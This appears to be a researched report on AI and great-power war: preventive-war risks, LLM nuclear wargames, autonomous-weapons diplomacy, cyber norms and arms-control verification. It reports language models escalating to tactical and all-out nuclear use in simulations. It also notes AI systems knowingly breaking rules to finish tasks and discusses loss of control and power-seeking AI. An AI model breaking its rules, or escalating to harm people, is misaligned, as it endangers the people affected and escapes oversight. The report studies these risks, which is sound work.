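States have sometimes started wars because they expected a rival to become too strong. For the same reason, a government might attack a rival's data centres if it believed the rival was about to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt this. An attack might not end the programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They also expect officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but this reason is weakening as AI companies' employees warn that AI research may soon be automated.

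The danger of war would be greatest if one side had clear evidence that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Leaders may accept enormous risks to prevent a decisive shift in power, as the United States did in 1962 when it risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, but an invasion could destroy the chip factories, which gives China a reason to wait.

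### Can regional wars draw in the great powers?

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang examine how smaller wars could lead to a great-power war. They use two simple models. The first follows a single regional war step by step:

Risk = rate of regional wars × share in which great powers back opposite sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share in which de-escalation succeeds)

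If great powers backed opposite sides in half of all regional wars, a fifth of those wars escalated, and de-escalation failed 1% of the time, one regional war in 1,000 would become a great-power war. That risk would double if AI-made disinformation or faster weapons raised the failure rate by just one percentage point, to 2%.

The second model covers the indirect effects of all regional wars together:

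Risk = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

An instability effect of 1 means that regional wars do not change the risk of great-power war, while an effect of 1.2 means that they raise it by 20%. The three researchers think the effect is probably above 1 but do not say by how much.

Regional wars could raise the instability effect partly by serving as testing grounds. In Ukraine, Russia's Lancet drones use Nvidia processors to recognise targets, and Ukraine's Avengers software marks about 12,000 possible targets a week. The war has cut some development times from years to months, and other armies have moved money into similar weapons. The researchers consider it almost certain that regional wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely, and think any increase may be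 modest.

The United States and the Soviet Union went through dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts without fighting a direct war. Kempkey and her co-authors attribute this to careful management of a danger that was always high. The record cannot settle how high the danger was, because if each of 40 conflicts had carried a 2% risk of direct war, there would still have been about a 45% chance of avoiding one in all 40. The record is also less reassuring for the present rivalry, since American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea.

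The paper does not estimate the overall risk of great-power war, so it cannot show how much of that risk comes from regional wars.

### When language models play the leaders

Researchers cannot experiment with real nuclear crises, so some simulate them with language models. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Much newer models have since replaced the ones in that study.

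In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of escalating further by accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

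At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
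| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model filled one of the two seats only 14 times, so 7% is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, but in both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose a lesser nuclear option and an accident escalated it. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

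The rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought a further advantage. Both sides lost military strength in the fighting, but no player had to live in a ruined country afterwards. In some scenarios the instructions also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, so its arguments for acting quickly are unsurprising.

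The results look very different when models answer individual questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many variations of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time and threatened to use them in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model.

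Part of this contrast arises because Payne counted whole games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 individual choices. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rules, deadlines and hostile opponents may explain much of the remaining difference.

The models' advice was also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), adding powers to a game made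 war 5 to 30 percentage points more common with all four models.

These simulations are useful evidence about the models. An officer who asks a model for options in a crisis could get advice that depends on the wording of the request, the deadline or chance. But the simulations are poor evidence about what governments would do, because real leaders fear for their own lives and families, listen to advisers who disagree, and can telephone the other side. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several severe crises. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but also that humanity may have been lucky to avoid nuclear war.

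### The triple risk argument

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that a race to superintelligence would endanger the United States because the country could lose, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They concluded that Washington should avoid provoking such a race.

The danger of losing depends on whether the winner gains a decisive advantage, which espionage or slow adoption could prevent. Even if the United States won, a president with sole control of the winning system could threaten democracy at home.

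The fear of losing can also be a reason to race. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should do so, partly because it could then give up some of a large lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on China not attacking before the United States wins. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead that way.

The danger of losing control of AI would exist without international rivalry, but a race would leave less time for safety research and make rivals less willing to share it. AI systems have already knowingly broken rules to complete their tasks, but it is much less certain that a more capable system would seek power over people. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, and a review that year found no good reason to be extremely confident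 either way.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that claims of such a race come almost entirely from people and companies linked to the United States. China officially aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a country can want the best AI industry without trying to build superintelligence first. However, China's public behaviour is weak evidence, because Beijing would have strong reasons to hide a superintelligence programme. American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing if it is not already doing so, but American restraint alone would not stop a secret Chinese programme.

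Much of the argument depends on superintelligence arriving soon and giving its owner enormous power. Without that, the powers would have much less reason to start a preventive war. False alarms, hidden intrusions and fears for nuclear forces could still turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war, because these dangers require only the kinds of AI that the three powers are already building.

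## What limits on military AI and cyber operations have the powers accepted?

The United States, China and Russia have not agreed to any treaty specifically on military AI or on cyber operations between states. The limits they have accepted are voluntary, and most rule out things that none of them was clearly planning to do. The general laws of war still apply to all three, whatever technology they use. For example, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Much of the diplomatic dispute is about whether those laws are enough for weapons that choose their own targets.

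### The demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). From 2024 an expert group led by the Netherlands worked on a draft, the "rolling text". The group's task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 said so.

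In 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for new rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the call in August 2026, warning that the world was close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, would authorise negotiations. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to draft a protocol, a binding addition to the convention. France, Germany and Italy joined the proposal, but Britain did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian. Seven states wanted to finish a treaty within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico,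 New Zealand and Panama.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia disrupted the first day of the conference, 16 November, by disputing the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, so a single state could block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed as its supporters tried to win over both countries.

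| When | What the conference would ask the experts to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Still disputed: "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
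| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account is based on what delegates said in the corridors. But the final wording it gives matches other reports.

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation said Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations. According to Jurist, Russia argued publicly that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It also cited its own earlier paper, which said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms and would largely let each state impose its own controls in line with the laws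 of war.

There are serious arguments against a treaty. A loosely worded ban could cover defensive guns such as the Phalanx, and a state could break the rules with a software change that inspectors would struggle to detect. These arguments justify careful drafting more than a refusal to negotiate, because the consensus rule would have let Russia and the United States reject a bad text at the end. They may have wanted to avoid the political pressure that formal negotiations would bring.

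### China's position

*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, lists the United States, Russia and Israel, but not China, as opponents of binding rules.

China has said since 2018 that it could support a ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it called an autonomous weapon "unacceptable" if it was lethal, operated with no human intervention at all, could not be stopped once launched, killed indiscriminately, and could learn to go beyond what its makers expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon. A drone that chose its own targets but could be stopped after launch would apparently remain legal, so a ban on these terms would constrain the PLA very little.

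### What the conference decided

The talks ended on 21 November. The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" in a foreign ministry statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes Thöni as saying that the work will clarify which weapons the laws of war prohibit and which they allow under regulation. Its report does not mention any Russian objections.

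The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days later its president, Spoljaric, argued in a statement to the UN Security Council, *ICRC president* (2026), that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" and that the head of Lex International said the decision just put the problem off for two more years. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could take a more negative view.

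The Swiss can point to one real change in the experts' mandate, which is now to produce an instrument rather than just elements of one. However, the decision does not restrict any weapon, and each of the three powers can still block a binding text in 2028 or keep the experts talking without finishing one.

The CCW's record is not encouraging. Its parties last restricted the use of particular weapons in 1995 and 1996, when they banned blinding lasers and tightened the rules on landmines. According to The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly too harsh, because the parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

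### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passes resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities, but they are not binding. A committee votes on each text first, usually in November, and the full Assembly votes about a month later.

The first resolution, in 2023, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In the committee, Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to the *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The United States voted in favour.

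The 2024 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons arranged talks in New York in 2025, open to all states, including those outside the CCW. It passed the committee by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In the full Assembly, 166 states, including the United States, supported it, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the three votes against. China did not oppose it.

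In its 2025 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the UN General Assembly asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to complete their work with a view to future negotiations, and warned of "an emerging arms race". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a committee vote of 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). This time the United States joined Russia in voting against, and China abstained.

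In the 2026 committee vote, 163 states supported the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than the year before.

Russia says that talks in New York duplicate and undermine those in Geneva. Its veto in Geneva also gives it a practical reason to prefer talks there. China also considers the CCW the right forum. The United States changed its position in 2025 after a change of administration, and the new position fits the preference for national controls that it later expressed in Geneva. The 2024 resolution had asked the United States for little more than further discussion, so supporting it did not mean that Washington was ready for a treaty.

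### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting.

The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, because its nuclear policy had required human involvement since 2022. China had not promised this so clearly before, but no public evidence shows that it was planning to let software launch its missiles. Xi is especially unlikely to want that, given how closely he controls the armed forces.

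The statement covers only the final decision, not the software that produces the warnings and options a president sees. A president could therefore keep full control over the decision and still act on a software error. Neither country promised inspections or described how it would keep the commitment. Russia was not part of the agreement.

Even so, the promise has some value because officials in either government could oppose any later plan to automate a launch by citing their president's public commitment.

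### The Shenzhen understanding

Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in conventional warfare when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the result was one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne quotes three versions of the result, all from Bessent ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

| Bessent's words | What they would rule out if taken literally |
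|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Any military decision by software alone, even in defensive guns such as the Phalanx |
| SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Large attacks run by software, but not smaller ones |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Starting a large operation without any human decision |

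The first version would be a major concession because American policy does not require a person to approve each target, and an unconditional rule would prohibit defensive weapons that both navies consider essential. The third would change almost nothing, since presidents and generals already decide when to launch major operations. Under it, a president could approve an air campaign and let software choose every target.

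The detailed public account comes from a television interview with Bessent, which is weak evidence of what the two governments agreed, and Bessent had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. A Chinese text could help to show which version Xi accepted. China could plausibly have accepted the general idea, because the PLA's official position is that human commanders have the final say over AI. That position also suggests that Xi could agree without changing any Chinese plans.

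Several terms in the understanding need definitions. "Involved" could mean approving each strike, monitoring it with the power to stop it, or setting the rules beforehand. A single drone attack may or may not count as "major". It is also unclear whether the understanding covers cyber operations, which can do serious damage without anyone firing a shot. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, but in the same interview he argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

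Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Import duties and the tariff truce are the main issues they have yet to settle, according to AsiaOne. They could also use the meeting to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The states that joined say they will review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test systems rigorously, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before other states signed up in November 2023.

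Much of the declaration repeats rules the Pentagon had already set, so it required little new of Washington. It may be more useful to smaller armed forces that lack such rules. The commitment to testing became inconvenient in 2025, when Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office. The declaration did not prevent the cut, and no other state had a legal way to object.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" that included human control over nuclear weapons. The United States supported it but China did not, though two months later in Lima Xi accepted much the same point on nuclear weapons.

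At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not endorse it. The document affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and asked states to share information, where national security allowed, on how they oversee them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but were unwilling to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Russia has not endorsed any of the three summits' documents.

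Support from the strongest military powers fell as the documents became more specific, though the change of government in Washington could also explain why the United States refused to sign. None of the documents was binding, so signing would not have forced either country to give up a weapon.

### Cyber norms

The UN's norms for cyberspace are the most widely shared of these limits, and all three powers have accepted them. In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, attack its computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021.

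The norm against cyberattacks on infrastructure was challenged within months. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denies involvement.

The norm also leaves room for much of what the powers want to do. It concerns damage, so it does not clearly prohibit stealing information or gaining access to a power grid for possible use in a war. Nor would it clearly prohibit the Volt Typhoon intrusions or the malicious software that the United States reportedly placed in Russia's power grid.

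In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi made a narrower promise that neither the United States nor China would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. This restricted something China had been doing on a large scale. The American security company FireEye found that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply by 2016. But the fall began in mid-2014, before the agreement, and Xi's reorganisation of the PLA and American criminal charges may explain much of it. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. The promise may have helped reduce the hacking for a while, especially since Washington had threatened sanctions just before the two leaders met.

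In July 2025 UN members agreed to create a permanent forum on cyber security, called the Global Mechanism, to replace a series of temporary groups. It began work in 2026. Delegates meet every year to discuss threats, norms, international law and help for countries with weak defences, and they decide by consensus. The forum cannot investigate an attack or punish the state behind it. Its main benefit is giving rivals a regular place to raise complaints and maintain diplomatic contacts.

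Russia wants to negotiate a binding treaty on information security, and China is also open to new legal obligations. The United States says that existing law is enough and doubts that other states would honour a treaty. On autonomous weapons, however, it is Russia that argues existing law is sufficient. Russia's interests may help explain the difference, since a treaty on information security could support its claim to control what Russians read online, while a treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict drones that it is using in Ukraine.

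### Positions by power and forum

| Forum or agreement | United States | China | Russia | Does it constrain them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW conference, 2026 | Opposed a mandate for binding rules; accepted two years of drafting | Accepted the drafting mandate; has supported a very narrow ban | Refused to "negotiate"; accepted the drafting mandate | Not yet |
| General Assembly resolutions | For in 2024, against in 2025 | Did not oppose in 2024; abstained in 2025 | Against in 2024 and 2025 | No; they are not binding |
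| Lima statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party | Slightly; it makes a later change of policy harder |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not a party | Depends on what "involved" and "major" mean |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Has not endorsed it | Has not endorsed it | Very little; it did not prevent cuts to American testing |
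| Summits on responsible military AI | Endorsed the texts of 2023 and 2024, but not 2026 | Endorsed only the text of 2023 | Endorsed none | Very little |
| UN cyber norms | Accepts them; opposes a new treaty | Accepts them; open to new obligations | Accepts them; wants a treaty | Little; they leave room for spying and hidden access |
| US-China promise on trade secrets, 2015 | Agreed | Agreed, but later broke it, according to American officials | Not a party | Perhaps for a few years |

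## What would make restraint possible between rivals?

Rivals have usually managed to limit a weapon when few states had to agree, each could see whether the others complied, and none had to give up something it thought it needed to survive. Some military uses of AI come close to meeting these conditions, but autonomy in weapons does not, because outsiders cannot see what software a weapon is running.

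### Why some agreements hold

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, examined attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the treaties of this century. They think an agreement has to be both desirable and feasible. States want one when they would rather deny a weapon to their enemies than keep it themselves. Feasibility depends on how clear the limit is, whether troops can obey it in battle, whether other states can verify compliance, and how many states have to take part.

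Whether rivals give up a weapon depends mostly on its military value. Most states have given up poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more terrible. Outright bans have also lasted better than rules on how to use a weapon. Between the world wars, naval powers agreed that submarines had to warn merchant ships before attacking. But a submarine had to surface to give the warning, which made it easy to ram or shell, and all sides dropped the rule during the Second World War.

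Scharre and Lamberth found that it hardly matters whether an agreement is legally binding, and that fear of retaliation matters much more. Hitler, for example, at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to bomb German ones. The finding offers a little hope that the voluntary promises Washington and Beijing have made about AI could hold, provided each would notice if the other broke them.

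### Four agreements and what became of them

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers to avoid an expensive arms race. For every five tons that Britain and the United States could each have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The treaty had no inspection clause, perhaps because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. It also didn't limit the number of smaller warships, so the powers competed in building cruisers until a second treaty in 1930. Japan resented its smaller share and let the limits expire in 1936.

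American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and some had collided, when the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. The two navies agreed not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, to use common signals and to meet every year to discuss complaints. The agreement did not limit any weapons. Serious incidents became much less common afterwards, though in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

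Also in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Each feared that it would have to build many more missiles if the other could shoot them down. They checked compliance mainly with satellites. In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against North Korea and Iran.

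The Biological Weapons Convention, which states also signed in 1972, banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but had no inspections. A state could take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the programme was not acknowledged until 1992, by President Boris Yeltsin. Diplomats later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose American defence research and company secrets.

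Military AI looks more like germ weapons than battleships, because engineers can do the forbidden work inside an ordinary building. The ABM Treaty also suggests that a bargain between the United States and China could fail because of what Russia, or a much smaller state, does.

### Counting missiles and checking software

A limit on military AI first needs a clear definition of what is banned. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" is much vaguer than "no gas", and compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century ban on using industrial technology in war. They are more hopeful about limits on particular uses. The number of states that must agree depends on the technology being limited. Two countries make nearly all the leading AI models, while dozens can build armed drones.

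Even a clear limit needs checking. Inspectors can count missiles, and they often need to examine only a sample. If a state has hidden 50 illegal missiles among 1,000, an inspector who examines 30 at random has about a 79% chance of finding at least one.

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every target, and an inspector examines 30 of 1,000 drones and finds that all 30 comply. The next day the owner installs new software that lets the whole fleet attack without a person's approval, leaving the airframes, cameras and radios unchanged.

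Scharre and Lamberth suggest that engineers might eventually solve this by monitoring software continuously or building limits into the hardware. A sealed chip, for example, could run only programs that both sides had approved. But before approving a program, the rival's experts would have to study it closely enough to know what it does, and they might learn how to fool it. The chip also could not show how carefully people use the drone, because an operator who approves a target every two seconds runs the same software as one who studies each picture.

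States could instead base limits on features that inspectors can see. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because inspectors could recognise the missile more easily than its payload. Scharre and Lamberth write that states worried about swarms could likewise ban all small armed drones. That seems hopeless now that Russia and Ukraine launch hundreds of thousands of them a month. The same approach might still work for large, rare systems, such as uncrewed submarines.

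The table sets out four things that a rival could check.

| Check | What it would show | What it would give away | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Their location, power use and perhaps number of chips | Targets for sabotage; the scale of a country's AI effort | What the chips are computing; small sites that run finished models |
| Test records | How often a system fails or picks the wrong target | The conditions that defeat it, such as a type of jamming | Tests the owner left out; later software changes |
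| Numbers of platforms | How many ships, aircraft and large drones a state has | Where its forces are and how many could fight | Which ones are autonomous; small drones in warehouses |
| Conduct in crises | Whether uncrewed ships keep their distance and officers answer calls | Little that a rival could not already see | How the same systems would behave in a war |

Computing sites are the best place to check limits on new frontier models, because training needs so many chips in one place. Checking military use there is much harder, since a finished model can run on a few chips at a headquarters. Scharre and Lamberth saw the small number of advanced chip makers as an opportunity for control, but warned that export controls could drive a rival to make its own chips. If China succeeds, a future agreement will have one less way of tracking who has advanced chips.

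States will be least willing to share test records, because a rival would learn the most from them about how a weapon works. The Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports in August 2026, so it is unlikely to share them with China.

### Options in order of the trust they need

**Hotlines and incident rules** need the least trust, because a state gains little by breaking them. According to the American account of President Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account referred more generally to continued talks. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which make rivals more transparent to each other. They are not arms control, because they do not restrict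 either country's AI programmes and include no verification or enforcement.

Two security experts proposed something more specific that month in a paired Brookings essay, *Advancing human control of military AI*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity on its networks, the other might mistake the response for an attack. An officer could then use the hotline to say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

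The existing hotline sets a poor precedent. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A new line would therefore help most if both governments decided beforehand which officers could answer and what they could say without permission.

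Rules for encounters could also cover machines. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels and how armed ones should signal before escalating. Each navy could write its own software, since the other would judge only what the ship did. But the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because the American and Soviet navies both wanted fewer collisions. China sometimes uses close encounters to press its claims in the South China Sea, so it may value such rules less.

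**Shared testing standards** need more trust because neither side can be sure that the other runs the tests. The two countries could begin by agreeing on test methods while keeping their results secret. One method might test whether a targeting system still recognises an ambulance under jamming.

Such standards depend on common terms. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that the lack of a shared understanding of "human control" is holding back standards for AI in nuclear forces. Jiang wants an agreed definition, because otherwise each country could use the same words to justify a different degree of autonomy. American and Chinese experts have begun this work by writing parallel lists of definitions, published as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The lists show where the two sides mean different things, but they do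 not bind either government.

**Limits on use** matter more and are harder to check. In the paired American essay, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

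The nuclear limit is the easiest to accept. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to hand over important decisions, and that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, can order a launch. Breaking Defense (2025) proposes extending the American and Chinese pledge to other nuclear powers and working out how to verify it. Verification would be difficult because a rival cannot see what software does inside a nuclear headquarters.

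Sisson's rule would still let both countries attack infrastructure as long as a person gave the order, and a victim could seldom tell whether anyone had. The rule would probably work mainly by giving officers in each side's chain of command a reason to refuse a system that attacks by itself. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement is also a limit on use, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it will work.

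**Limits on systems** need the most trust. They include bans on a type of weapon, which the experts in Geneva may write into their draft by 2028, and caps on the power of AI models, as in the American proposals to pace frontier AI. Robin Geiss, the director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said on 30 June 2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now and called for pragmatic dialogue (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). But he also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped that the United States and China would take it up. The two governments would first need a way to tell when a model inside a closed data centre had crossed a threshold.

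### Strength, cheating and shared dangers

Some strategists expect restraint to follow from strength, since a state that is winning the race to build a weapon has little reason to bargain over it. The INF Treaty supports this view, as Moscow agreed to scrap its missiles four years after the United States began putting its own in Western Europe. *Artificial intelligence arms control*, a post about a paper co-written with Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, calls independent, cutting-edge AI essential to being a great power. CNAS (2026) presents talks on AI and nuclear weapons as a way for President Trump to demonstrate American strength.

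A stronger rival gives the weaker side a reason to negotiate, but the stronger side may conclude that it need not give anything up. The United States did make a concession, destroying its new missiles as part of the bargain. American and Chinese AI models are nearly equal in capability, so each government can hope to negotiate from a better position next year, and both may keep waiting.

Another objection is that partial rules favour cheaters. The Soviet germ programme is the worst case. The United States also accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty and withdrew from it in 2019, while China had never been bound by it. Cheating with software could be even harder to catch, since the first proof might come in battle.

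How much a government gains by breaking a rule depends on the rule. Ignoring a hotline would gain it almost nothing, but secretly preparing its drones to choose their own targets could give it a large advantage on the first day of a war, when jamming cuts both sides' links to their drones. The safest rules are therefore those a state would want to follow even if its rival broke them. Most of the Brookings proposals meet this standard, because no sensible government wants software to start an attack on a nuclear power's command system. A ban on autonomous drones does not meet it, at least for a country that expects heavy jamming.

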